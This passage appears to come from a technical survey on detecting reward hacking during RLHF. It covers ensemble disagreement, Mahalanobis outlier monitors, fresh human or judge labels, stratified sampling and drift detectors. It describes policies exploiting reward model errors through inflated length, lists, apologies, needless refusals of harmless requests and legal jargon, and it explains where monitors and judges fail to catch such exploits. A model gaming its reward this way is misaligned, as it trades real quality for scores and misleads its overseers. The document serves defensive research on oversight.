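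The detection method is called an energy score. For responses a and b it is

S = −log(e^r(x, a) + e^r(x, b))

and a higher value marks a less familiar pair. It needs only the reward model's outputs, which is useful when a developer has no access to the model's internals or training data. But it detects modestly at best. At a threshold with a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was still between 60% and 72%. For policy training there is also a more basic problem, because the energy score falls as the reward scores rise. A pair with scores of 2 and 1 has an energy score of −2.3, and if training raises both scores by 3 points, the energy score drops to −5.3. The responses now appear more familiar, even if the extra points come from an exploit. The method can work when a shift lowers the scores, as translation evidently tended to do, but policy training pushes them up.

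Translation and random word changes are also only rough approximations of what a policy does, and LeVine and colleagues tested a single reward model. Later evidence agrees with their accuracy results, however. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys reward models for reasoning tasks and concludes that many still perform worse when the format of the reasoning changes, or when the questions change in domain or difficulty. This is especially true of models that output a score directly.

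### Response length and repeated phrases

Simple text statistics are easier to interpret because a developer can check them by reading the responses. Common choices are average length, the share of responses in a given format, and the frequency of particular phrases. A large change in one of these suggests that the reward model favors that feature, and a value far outside the range of the preference data suggests that the reward model is extrapolating.

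Eisenstein and colleagues tracked such statistics in three tasks. Reddit summaries doubled in length during training with an ensemble of reward models, as did the longest passage they shared with the original post. The summaries that annotators preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected, so training had greatly exaggerated a weak preference. In a second summarization task, where the reward was factual consistency with the source, the summaries became shorter and mentioned fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. An alarm on length therefore has to respond to both increases and decreases.

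In the third task, dialogue, lists became common. Lists had appeared in roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so an audit of the preference data would not have singled them out as a risk. Developers can partly avoid guessing the feature in advance by counting every short phrase and ranking phrases by how much their frequency has grown since training began. This would probably have caught the persistent apologies described earlier.

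Counting can miss a misleading argument or a falsely confident tone, since neither may leave a fixed phrase to count, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* compares chasing one artifact after another to whack-a-mole. Longer answers can also be an improvement if the early ones were too brief. The survey describes a complementary approach called Evaluator Stress Tests, which makes controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training and scores them again. If changing only the format moves the score a lot, the reward model is sensitive to format. This tests how the reward model responds to a feature as well as how common the feature is, but someone still has to choose which changes to try.

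### Disagreement between reward models

Developers can also train several reward models on the same preferences and score each response with all of them. If the models agreed on the original data but disagree on the current outputs, at least some of them must now be wrong. Developers usually measure this disagreement by the variance or standard deviation of the scores for a single response. The models need a common zero point first, which Eisenstein and colleagues supplied by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair toward zero. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) compared ten reward models built on the same 2-billion-parameter language model and found substantial variation that constant offsets between the models could not explain.

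Eisenstein and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that reward models disagree more as the policy moves away from its starting point. They pretrained five language models that differed only in random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out summary comparisons, the 770-million-parameter reward models averaged 69.3% accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points, so accuracy barely distinguished them. Every 2,000 steps of policy training, the researchers sampled five summaries per post and measured how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, and it fell most when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models with different pretraining seeds also agreed much less than those that shared a pretrained model, which makes them better for a monitor.

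Coste and colleagues used disagreement as a penalty. Their policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the gold reward model had 7 billion, and five 44-million-parameter reward models formed the main ensemble. One rule took the lowest of the five scores. Another subtracted a multiple λ of the variance from the average:

R = average of the five scores − λ · variance of the five scores

In best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final gold reward by up to about 30% over the average single reward model when the labels were clean, and by up to about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimization, but they needed a KL penalty to eliminate it. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough to do this without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which reduced performance considerably. Plain averaging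 still overoptimized in best-of-n sampling with noisy labels, so the disagreement between ensemble members must have contained information about which high scores were wrong. But the gold model had labeled the training data for all five members, so the experiment could not include errors that every member might have learned from human labels.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a more cautious conclusion. Lists became common in policies trained against three of the five individual reward models, and also in the policy trained against the whole ensemble. All the models scored lists too highly, so their disagreement provided no protection. The researchers explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

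A simple model shows why disagreement cannot reveal this kind of error. Suppose that each of J reward models makes an error c + uⱼ, where c is common to all of them and uⱼ is specific to one, and all these parts are independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, derive

variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J

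where disagreement is the average squared distance of the J scores from their mean. The common part appears only in the first formula. Take five reward models, each with an error variance of 1.25. If the common part accounts for 1 and the individual part for 0.25, the average score has an error variance of 1.05 and the disagreement is 0.2. If the whole error is individual, the average score's error variance is only 0.25, but the disagreement is 1. The more reliable ensemble disagrees five times as much.

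Afrin and Shihab also prove that no statistic computed from the reward models' scores can detect an error common to all the models. Adding any quantity h to the true quality of each response and subtracting the same h from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so the scores alone can't distinguish the two cases. Detecting a common error requires outside evidence about quality or additional assumptions.

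In practice, reward models seem to share much of their error. If errors have an average correlation ρ, J reward models reduce error only as much as J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones would. In an audit of real reward models, Afrin and Shihab estimated that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent models, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth fewer than two independent ones. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because they measured errors relative to another learned judge, and noise in that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel. In a separate test on grade-school math problems, five reward models together selected slightly better answers than single ones did, but taking the lowest score or penalizing disagreement did not clearly beat plain averaging. The policy in that test solved only 3% of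 the problems, which left little room for differences to appear.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty: ensembles of small output networks, ensembles of lightweight adapters, random dropout of parts of the network, and a Bayesian version of the final layer. No method was consistently best across three training datasets and base models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The choice of starting model mattered more, and methods that keep the language model fixed worked much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tests existing methods on three preference datasets. The scores they selected were usually more reliable than randomly selected ones, but results varied with the dataset and the metric. *RewardUQ* uses a fixed benchmark and deliberately leaves out policy training, so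 its rankings may not hold for outputs that a policy has optimized against the reward model.

The Bayesian layer performed best in most of *RewardUQ*'s settings. Unlike an ensemble, it measures distance from the training data directly, so it does not depend on several models making different errors. Its uncertainty for a response is √(zᵀH⁻¹z). Here z is the vector that the language model produces just before the final layer turns it into a score, and the matrix H summarizes how the vectors of preferred and rejected responses differed in the training data. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction in which the vectors in each training pair hardly differed.

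### Distance in the reward model's internal representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, developed this idea of distance into a monitor for policy training. It relies on a special reward model called InfoRM, which has an information bottleneck between the text and the score. An encoder turns each response into a normal distribution over short vectors, typically with 128 or 256 dimensions. A small network then computes the score from a vector s drawn from that distribution. For a preferred response w and a rejected response l, training maximizes

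log σ(g(s_w) − g(s_l)) − β · (KL_w + KL_l)

where g is the small network and each KL term measures how far the encoder's distribution for that response is from a standard normal distribution. Without the second part, this is the ordinary reward model objective. The KL terms put a price on information, since the encoder can distinguish responses only by moving their distributions away from the standard normal. Details that do not help to predict preferences are not worth the price and tend to disappear from the representation.

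The bottleneck cannot directly remove a misleading feature that predicts the labels, as length often does. But Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM produced substantially shorter responses than policies trained with a standard reward model, so the bottleneck seems to weaken the bias toward length in practice.

The monitor works in four steps. Before policy training, developers pass a set of responses from the starting policy through InfoRM and compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors. During training, they compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new response's vector s:

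d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Mahalanobis distance gives more weight to deviations in directions where the starting policy's outputs varied little. If two uncorrelated dimensions have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5, a move of 2 units gives a distance of 1 along the first and 4 along the second. In a test on one model and dataset, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while Euclidean and cosine distance failed to separate them.

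The third step turns the distance into a probability. If the starting policy's vectors follow a multivariate normal distribution with k dimensions, d² follows a chi-squared distribution with k degrees of freedom. A response's p-value is the probability that a random draw from this distribution exceeds the response's d². With 128 dimensions, d² averages 128 for the starting policy, and the p-value falls below 0.01 when d² exceeds about 168. The last step computes the share of responses with a p-value below the chosen level, usually 0.01. Miao and colleagues call this share the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, or MOP. At the 0.01 level, an unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%.

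That baseline is only approximate, because the published method includes two adjustments. Miao and colleagues apply an additional mapping to the vectors to make hacked responses stand out more, and they discard extreme responses from the starting policy so that the rest are closer to normally distributed. Discarding extremes shrinks the estimated covariance, which increases the distances of new responses. Developers using the method should measure MOP on fresh responses from the starting policy before they interpret any increase.

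#### What the experiments found

Miao and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned each model on ShareGPT conversations, trained reward models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and examined responses to prompts from 15 datasets. They used GPT-4 to classify responses as hacked or not, with instructions that listed three signs of hacking: severe repetition, refusal of harmless requests out of excessive caution, and long stretches of irrelevant content.

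For all four models and all 15 datasets, the responses that GPT-4 marked as hacked lay far from the starting policy's outputs in InfoRM's representation, while the trained policies' other responses stayed close to them. MOP started low and then rose sharply for policies trained against a standard reward model. Their win rate against the starting policy, as judged by GPT-4, also declined late in training. MOP stayed low for policies trained with InfoRM and for those with an added penalty on the Mahalanobis distance. The result for the penalty is weaker evidence of good behavior, because the penalty acts on the same distance that MOP measures.

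The labels limit what we can conclude from these results. Repetition, needless refusals and irrelevant text are failures that a person skimming the outputs would also notice. GPT-4 was not told to mark flattery, confident falsehoods or excessive lists, so the experiments do not establish that such responses would be outliers. GPT-4 also judged the win rates, so anything it tends to miss would affect both kinds of evidence. Miao and colleagues show the separation mainly in plots, without the false alarm rates a developer would need to set up an alarm.

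The method also does not work with every reward model. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were more scattered and did not reliably correspond to hacked responses. A developer with a standard reward model would have to train an InfoRM model alongside it as a monitor. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* nevertheless describes signals from inside the reward model as promising, because some hacked outputs look normal. A later section describes a controller that monitors preference subspaces during training.

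MOP has the same reference problem as KL divergence. It measures distance from the starting policy's outputs, but the reward model was trained on Anthropic's comparisons, which contain responses written by other models. Computing μ and Σ from those responses would measure distance from the reward model's training data more directly. Even then, MOP would not distinguish a response that is unfamiliar because it repeats itself from one that is unfamiliar because it is better than anything the starting policy wrote. This problem hardly arose in these experiments because the trained policies' normal responses stayed near the starting policy's. It would be more serious in a run meant to teach the policy a new way of answering. MOP also would not rise when the reward model makes errors on familiar-looking responses, which selection can exploit too.

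#### Early stopping and tuning

Miao and colleagues also used MOP to choose a training setting for InfoRM: β, the weight of the penalty on information. MOP rose sharply late in training when β was below 0.1 and stayed low when it was 0.1 or more. They recommend 0.1 because a higher value might also remove useful information. In a separate comparison, 0.1 also gave the best GPT-4 win rate.

To test early stopping, Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. On AlpacaFarm and Anthropic's helpfulness prompts, the resulting policy had a much higher GPT-4 win rate than one trained to the end, and it also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty. This is encouraging because the stopping rule used no new preference labels. But the test covered one model and two datasets, and the researchers do not specify the MOP value at which to stop.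 They also do not compare the rule with stopping after a fixed number of steps or at a fixed KL divergence, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from MOP rather than from stopping earlier.

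## Measuring the reward model's errors on current outputs

To find out whether the policy's new responses are better or worse, a developer needs fresh labels for them from a source independent of the reward model. A few hundred labels are enough to estimate roughly how often the reward model misranks current responses and how far it overestimates the policy's progress.

### Accuracy, calibration and the gap between score and truth

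On-policy pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs of current responses that the reward model ranks correctly. For a prompt x, two responses a and b from the current policy, and true reward v,

accuracy = P[r(x, a) − r(x, b) has the same sign as v(x, a) − v(x, b)]

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a chosen distribution of pairs, so a reward model's accuracy can vary between distributions. During policy training, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts. Accuracy measured on other prompts or other models' responses may therefore be misleading.

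Accuracy does not measure the size of score differences, which matters because a larger difference pushes the policy harder during training. Calibration error compares the reward model's confidence with its accuracy, bin by bin. If the model is about 90% confident on 200 pairs of current responses and matches the labels on only 140, it is overconfident by about 20 points in that bin. A model that was 78% confident on every pair and right on 78% of them would have no calibration error, but its confidence would not help anyone find its mistakes. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (coded as 1 or 0), penalizes uninformative predictions as well as miscalibrated ones. It would be 0.17 for this model and 0 for a perfect one.

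The gap between score and truth is the average score minus the average true reward, so both must be on the same scale. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed scale, but developers can convert them into predicted win rates. If the reward model predicts that the current policy's responses beat the starting policy's 85% of the time, and annotators prefer them 65% of the time, the gap is 20 percentage points. This comparison can reveal an exploit that on-policy accuracy misses. Suppose every current response contains the same overvalued apology. When two current responses are compared, the apology raises both scores equally, so the reward model may still rank them correctly while greatly overestimating how much the policy has improved.

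### What accuracy on a fixed benchmark predicts

Accuracy on a fixed test set can't reveal drift, but high accuracy before training could still predict a good result afterwards. Several recent studies have tested whether it does.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. On most of them, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with performance in best-of-16 sampling. The KL divergence between best-of-16 sampling and the model that wrote the responses is at most 1.8 nats.

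The benchmark predicted the results of policy training much less well. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. A reward model that scored 49.8 on the benchmark raised the policy's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to 60.2, and one that scored 68.7 raised it to 59.8. One that scored 72.9 raised it only to 54.5, but it was built on a different base model from the policy's. The researchers found that such a mismatch, or a mismatch in training prompts, considerably reduced the gains. The worst reward models, which they had trained on reversed preferences, did produce poor policies. The benchmark can therefore be used to rule out bad reward models, but it is a poor guide for choosing among decent ones.

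*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) found that a reward model's accuracy only weakly predicted how much the policy improved, even when accuracy was measured on examples from the policy's training set. The study trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters against each of 13 reward models and used another reward model as the gold standard. The rank correlation between accuracy and the gain in gold reward stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

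Their theory helps to explain why. In a simplified model of policy training, each response has a logit, an unnormalized log-probability, which changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the response's current probability and V is the policy's current average score. Training makes a response more likely only if it scores above V. If a bad response scores below V, it hardly matters whether the reward model ranks it above or below another response. If it scores above V, the error does harm. Shang and colleagues therefore tried an accuracy measure that ignores errors in which all the rejected responses score below V. It usually predicted the gains better, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4.

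The factor π(y) suggests that errors on very rare responses are harmless too. But Shang and colleagues prove this only for responses whose initial probability is below a limit that shrinks exponentially with training time, so a rare exploit could still come to dominate the policy's outputs in a long run. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports a significantly higher correlation with PPO results than other benchmarks, but a benchmark built before training can't include the responses of the policy that training will produce.

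### Sources of fresh labels

Four sources can supply labels for current responses. They differ in price and speed, but most importantly in how often they make the same mistakes as the reward model. When a label and the reward model are wrong in the same way, the error counts as a success.

| Source | Cost | Delay | Errors shared with the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human comparisons | Highest, paid per comparison | Hours to weeks | Few, except where annotators' own mistakes shaped the training labels |
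| Second reward model on held-out data | One more reward model to train, and part of the preference data | Almost none | Many |
| Stronger model as judge | Often less than a cent per judgement | Minutes to hours | Possibly many, especially among confident errors |
| Answer key | Very low once it exists | Almost none | Few |

#### Human comparisons

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested their reward model rigorously by saving the policy at several points during training and having people compare the versions. The policies improved significantly, but the crowdworkers' ratings did not match the reward model's predictions. Bai and colleagues attributed a significant part of the mismatch to distribution shift. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons had been very well calibrated on held-out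 data, so good calibration before policy training did not guarantee accurate predictions later. They call collecting human comparisons this way "slow and expensive", so they also looked for a substitute.

Noise in human labels hides part of any decline in the reward model's accuracy. Suppose that annotators are right 77% of the time, the rate at which Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with researchers, and that their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. A reward model with a true accuracy of 90% will then agree with 72% of the labels. If its true accuracy falls to 80%, agreement falls only to 66%.

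Accuracy can also decline because the comparisons have become harder. One of Bai and colleagues' reward models was 74% accurate on pairs from early models, 70% on pairs from models that selected their best responses, and 67% on pairs from policies trained with reinforcement learning. It had been trained on data from all three groups, so the drop isn't obviously due to unfamiliar data. Bai and colleagues suggest that better responses are harder to tell apart. Having a second annotator judge the same pairs would help show whether people also find them harder. If agreement between annotators has fallen as much as the reward model's accuracy, the reward model may be doing about as well as before.

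#### A second reward model trained on held-out data

Bai and colleagues' cheaper test works like the split between training and test data in supervised learning. They divided their preference comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half. They then trained policies against a "train" model and scored the same responses with "test" models, which had no influence on the policy. One experiment used a 52-billion-parameter train model for policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The other used a train model of the same size as the policy. Seven sizes of test model scored each policy throughout training.

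In every case, the train and test scores agreed closely at first and then diverged, with the test model giving the lower score. In the main example, they diverged after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones. This is good evidence that policies learn to exploit errors specific to one reward model, but Bai and colleagues caution that the experiments are not conclusive, because the two models' failures may be correlated.

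In the normal model from earlier sections, this correlation can hide most of the overestimate. Let true reward have variance 1, and let each reward model's error have a common part with variance 1 and an individual part with variance 0.25. A response that scores 3 on the train model has an expected test score of 3 × 2/2.25 = 2.67 and an expected true reward of 3/2.25 = 1.33. The two scores differ by 0.33, but the train model overestimates true reward by 1.67, five times as much. A growing difference between the models is therefore a reason for concern, but a small one is only weak evidence that the train model is accurate. Two models trained from the same base model on the same annotators' labels probably share much of their error.

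#### A stronger model as judge

Language models can label thousands of responses quickly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had three fast, lower-priced models make 5,003 judgements each. Each model's judgements cost about $2 to $20 and took 14 to 105 minutes. The models applied written criteria to single submissions, so the cost of pairwise comparisons would differ somewhat.

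The study also gives a reason to distrust agreement between a judge and a reward model. It included Jev, which resembles a reward model in that it returns probabilities over fixed answers without writing any text. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second model of this type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive judges from the same vendors repeated the errors too. Policy training favors responses that a reward model confidently overrates, so a judge that shared this many of the reward model's errors would approve most of the exploits it was supposed to catch.

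*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that the overlap between judges' errors in pairwise judgements depends heavily on which models are used. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91–93% accurate on a reward model benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between frontier judges and small open-weight ones was only 0.07.

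These findings may be compatible. The small judges were right only about 66% of the time, so many of their errors were probably close calls, whereas Rao and Callison-Burch looked at confident errors. Neither study used responses from a policy trained against the model being checked. The frontier judges averaged only 71% accuracy on a dataset of safety preferences, so a developer needs some human labels to measure a judge's accuracy on the task at hand.

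Shared errors make a panel of judges less informative than the same number of independent judges, as with ensembles of reward models. In one of Hossain and colleagues' examples, ten judges voted on 100 pairs. Treating the 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant difference (z = 2.03), but treating each pair as one observation did not (z = 1.52).

A judge may also favor the policy itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models whose answers were more like their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The relationship remained after controlling for accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies a mechanism in which a judge marks a wrong answer as correct because it would have given the same answer. Using a judge from the policy's own model family is therefore risky.

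#### An answer key

For mathematics problems with known answers, a program can check every response the policy writes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used such checks to track a reward model throughout a training run. The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote 8 answers to each of 32 problems per step for 100 steps, or 25,600 answers. A 26-billion-parameter reward model estimated the probability that each final answer was correct, which served as the reward. Before training the policy, Agnihotri and Kapoor had adjusted the reward model's probabilities with two parameters fitted to 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They used the answer key only to check the policy's answers, not to train it.

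The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout the run, so the reward model slightly underestimated accuracy. Growing exploitation would have pushed the reward up relative to accuracy. The reward model's calibration error across the run was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that was built on the same language model and took its probabilities from next-word predictions. On a separate test, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as the 76.9% it reached with the answer key as the reward. With random rewards, it reached only 72.8%.

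The AUROC was 0.956, meaning that a randomly chosen correct answer scored higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 95.6% of the time. This figure includes comparisons between answers to different problems, so the reward model's ability to tell easy problems from hard ones raises it. The training algorithm used only differences between answers to the same problem. When just one of the eight answers to a problem was correct, the reward model ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. The signal was therefore useful, but much less accurate within a problem than the AUROC suggests.

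This was an easy case for several reasons. The reward model only had to predict whether an answer was correct, whereas a human preference combines many qualities that people weigh differently. The reward model was also about 15 times the size of the policy, and the main result comes from one run of 100 steps. Even within mathematics, the calibration did not hold in a second run on 1,758 problems that the starting policy mostly failed. There, the average predicted probability of a correct answer was 0.28, and the true accuracy was 0.17.

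An answer key can also show that a policy is getting worse while its reward rises. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a policy trained on legal questions raised its proxy reward from −0.35 at step 15 to −0.09 at step 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so a KL alarm would probably have missed the decline. By the end of training, the policy had gone from right to wrong on 141 of 320 held-out questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

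When a reliable answer key exists, developers can usually train on it directly, so using one to measure a reward model's errors is mainly useful for research on reward models. Answer keys also have errors. Shang and colleagues note that mathematics checkers usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread an answer, and that unit tests for code are always incomplete.

### How many responses to label, and which ones

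With simple random sampling, the number of labelled pairs needed for a 95% interval of ±m around an accuracy of p is approximately

n = 1.96² · p(1 − p) / m²

For p = 0.78 and m = 0.03, this gives about 730 pairs. An interval of ±1.5 points would take four times as many. The difference between two 730-pair checks has an interval of about ±4.2 points, so two checks can't reliably detect a fall of 3 points. The next section covers rules for deciding when a stream of labels shows a real change.

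The sample has to be random. If a developer labelled 730 of 10,000 pairs and found 78% of them correct, then from the labels alone, overall accuracy could be anywhere from about 6% to 98%, because the other 9,270 pairs could all be wrong or all right. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) derives bounds of this kind and notes that random sampling provides the guarantees about estimation error.

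Uniform random sampling is a poor way to find errors among the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that these errors do the most damage because the ideal policy weights responses exponentially by score. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives an example in which a long, methodical but wrong answer to a mathematics problem scored higher than 99.8% of all responses. A uniform sample of 730 responses would include only one or two from that top 0.2%.

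Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the pairs into groups, called strata, and sampling each one separately. Suppose 5% of pairs contain a response with an unusually high score for its prompt, and the reward model is right on 40% of these pairs and 80% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is then 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 80% = 78%. If it was 80% accurate in both groups at the last check, overall accuracy has fallen by only 2 points, which is within the margin of error. A uniform sample of 730 would contain about 37 of the high-scoring pairs, enough to measure the reward model's accuracy on them to within 16 points.

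Now suppose the developer labels 250 pairs from the top group and 480 from the rest. The interval for the top group narrows to ±6 points, and it becomes clear that the reward model does worse than chance there. The simple average of all 730 labels would be 66%, which is too low because the sample contains too many difficult pairs. Weighting each group's accuracy by its share of all pairs corrects this:

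accuracy = Σ (share of group h) · (accuracy in group h)

This brings the estimate back to 78%, with an interval of ±3.4 points instead of ±3.0. The method works even if the reward model's scores are badly wrong, because it uses them only to sort pairs into groups.

The standard advice on stratified sampling aims to estimate the overall average precisely. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends sampling each group in proportion to its size. When good predictions of the model's performance are available, it also suggests Neyman allocation, which samples large and variable groups more heavily. In this example, Neyman allocation would assign only about 44 of the 730 labels to the top group. A developer looking for exploits should assign more labels to that group and accept a slightly less precise average.

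The developer should also choose the group sizes before seeing any labels. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) warns that pooling all the labels can bias the estimate if the first batch determines where later ones are collected.

Human and automatic labels can also be combined. In the simplest version of prediction-powered inference, a judge labels a large sample, people label a small random part of it, and

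estimate = accuracy according to the judge + average correction from the human labels

If the reward model's accuracy is 83% by the judge's labels, and human labels give a figure 5 points lower on the pairs that have both, the corrected estimate is 78%. With a very large sample of judge labels, an interval of ±3 points takes about 630 human labels if the judge and the annotators disagree on 15% of pairs, and about 210 if they disagree on 5%. People often disagree with each other about preferences more than 15% of the time, so the method may save only a modest number of human labels. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) combines this method with stratified sampling, which would allow a separate correction for the highest-scoring responses, where the judge is most likely to share the reward model's errors.

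Annotators can record what is wrong with a response as well as which response is better. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robot policies whose overall success rate rose during training while one kind of failure became more common. Counting failures by type could reveal such a change, which an accuracy figure would not.

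## Drift detectors and monitoring windows

A drift detector reads a stream of numbers as they arrive and raises an alarm when the evidence of a change passes a threshold. For a reward model, the numbers can be fresh labels, gaps between score and truth, or distances in an internal representation. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes the time of the alarm as

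τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Z_t) > b

where Z₁, …, Z_t are the values so far, W is a statistic computed from them and b is the threshold. A lower threshold shortens the detection delay, the time between the change and the alarm, but causes more false alarms. An alarm also establishes only that something has changed. As *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out, research on detectors leaves open what to do next, which is the subject of a later section.

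### DDM for right-or-wrong labels

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), introduced in 2004, takes a stream of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each error. Fresh preference labels suit it well: the value is 1 when the reward model and the annotator prefer different responses. After t labels, let p be the error rate so far and s its standard error:

s = √(p(1 − p)/t)

Whenever p + s reaches a new minimum, the method saves the current values as p_min and s_min. Pesaranghader, Viktor and Paquet (2017), in *Reservoir of Diverse Adaptive Learners and Stacking Fast Hoeffding Drift Detection Methods*, give the two rules:

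warning if p + s ≥ p_min + 2·s_min

alarm if p + s ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

Suppose a reward model has been wrong on 22% of 1,000 labels. Then s_min is 1.3 percentage points, and the alarm threshold is 22 + 3 × 1.3 = 25.9%. If the error rate on new labels then jumps to 30%, the average over all labels rises slowly because the 1,000 old labels still count. After 210 new labels the average is 23.4%, and adding the standard error of 1.2 points gives a warning. The alarm comes after about 550 new labels, when the average is 24.8% and the standard error is 1.1 points. With 500 labels per round, the alarm comes early in the second round after the jump, delayed further by the time annotators need.

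The delay depends on how many labels came before the jump. With 5,000 old labels, it is about 890 labels, because the old ones dilute the average more. With 250, it is about 1,300, because s_min is 2.6 points and the threshold is almost 30%. A developer therefore can't speed up detection simply by restarting the average often.

DDM needs almost no memory, and its rules are easy to check by hand. Its main weakness is that p_min and s_min come from the best stretch so far, so a lucky run of labels can set the threshold too low. The method also assumes that the error rate stays constant or falls when there is no drift. This assumption fails if comparisons become harder as the policy improves.

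### Page–Hinkley for the gap between score and truth

The Page–Hinkley test is a variant of the cumulative sum test that Page published in 1954. It takes any stream of numbers and adds up how far each one lies above the average so far. For values x₁, x₂, … with running average x̄_t,

m_t = m_{t−1} + (x_t − x̄_t − δ)

alarm if m_t − (lowest m so far) > λ

The tolerance δ is the size of deviation to ignore, and λ is the alarm threshold. While the stream is stable, each value lowers m by about δ on average. After the stream's average rises, m increases from its minimum.

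This test suits the gap between the reward model's predicted win rate and the win rate from fresh labels, because the gap can take any value and a developer mainly wants to know whether it is growing. Suppose the gap has averaged 5 points over 20 rounds, δ is 1 point and λ is 15 points. If the gap jumps to 10 points, the first new round adds 10 − 5.2 − 1 = 3.8 points to m, because the running average has already moved to 5.2. Later rounds add slightly less, and the alarm comes in the fifth. If the gap instead grows by half a point per round, the alarm comes in the eleventh round, when the gap is 10.5 points.

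*Drift-Aware RL-based Wavelet Denoising for Network-Traffic Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses a two-sided version that also detects falls, and multiplies the previous sum by a forgetting factor of at most 1. A factor below 1 reduces the influence of old noise, but it can hide a slow change completely. With a factor of 0.9, if each value exceeds the average plus the tolerance by 1 point, the sum can never rise above 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 points, so a threshold of 15 would never trigger an alarm. A factor of 1 is therefore safer for detecting slow reward model drift.

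The test has no standard settings. A higher λ gives fewer false alarms but more missed changes, and the right value depends on how noisy the gap is. A developer can estimate the noise by labelling several batches from the same saved version of the policy, because the true gap is the same for all of them.

### ADWIN for plentiful, bounded values

Adaptive windowing, or ADWIN, keeps a window of recent values and adjusts its length to the data. Each new value joins the window. The algorithm then considers every way of splitting the window into an older part W₁ and a newer part W₂. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε for some split, it raises an alarm, discards W₁ and checks the remaining window again. Otherwise the window keeps growing. In the version that Komiyama, Fouché and Honda (2021), in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyze, values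 lie between 0 and 1 and the threshold is

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2|W₁|)) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2|W₂|))

where |W₁| and |W₂| are the numbers of values in each part. Here δ controls the false alarm rate and is unrelated to the tolerance in Page–Hinkley. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded random values can stray from its expected value, whatever their distribution.

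That generality requires more labels. The table shows how many new labels DDM and ADWIN need to detect drift after 1,000 labels at 22% error, assuming the observed error rates exactly match the true ones.

| Change in the error rate | DDM | ADWIN with δ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| Jumps to 45% | 130 | 100 |
| Jumps to 30% | 550 | 5,300 |
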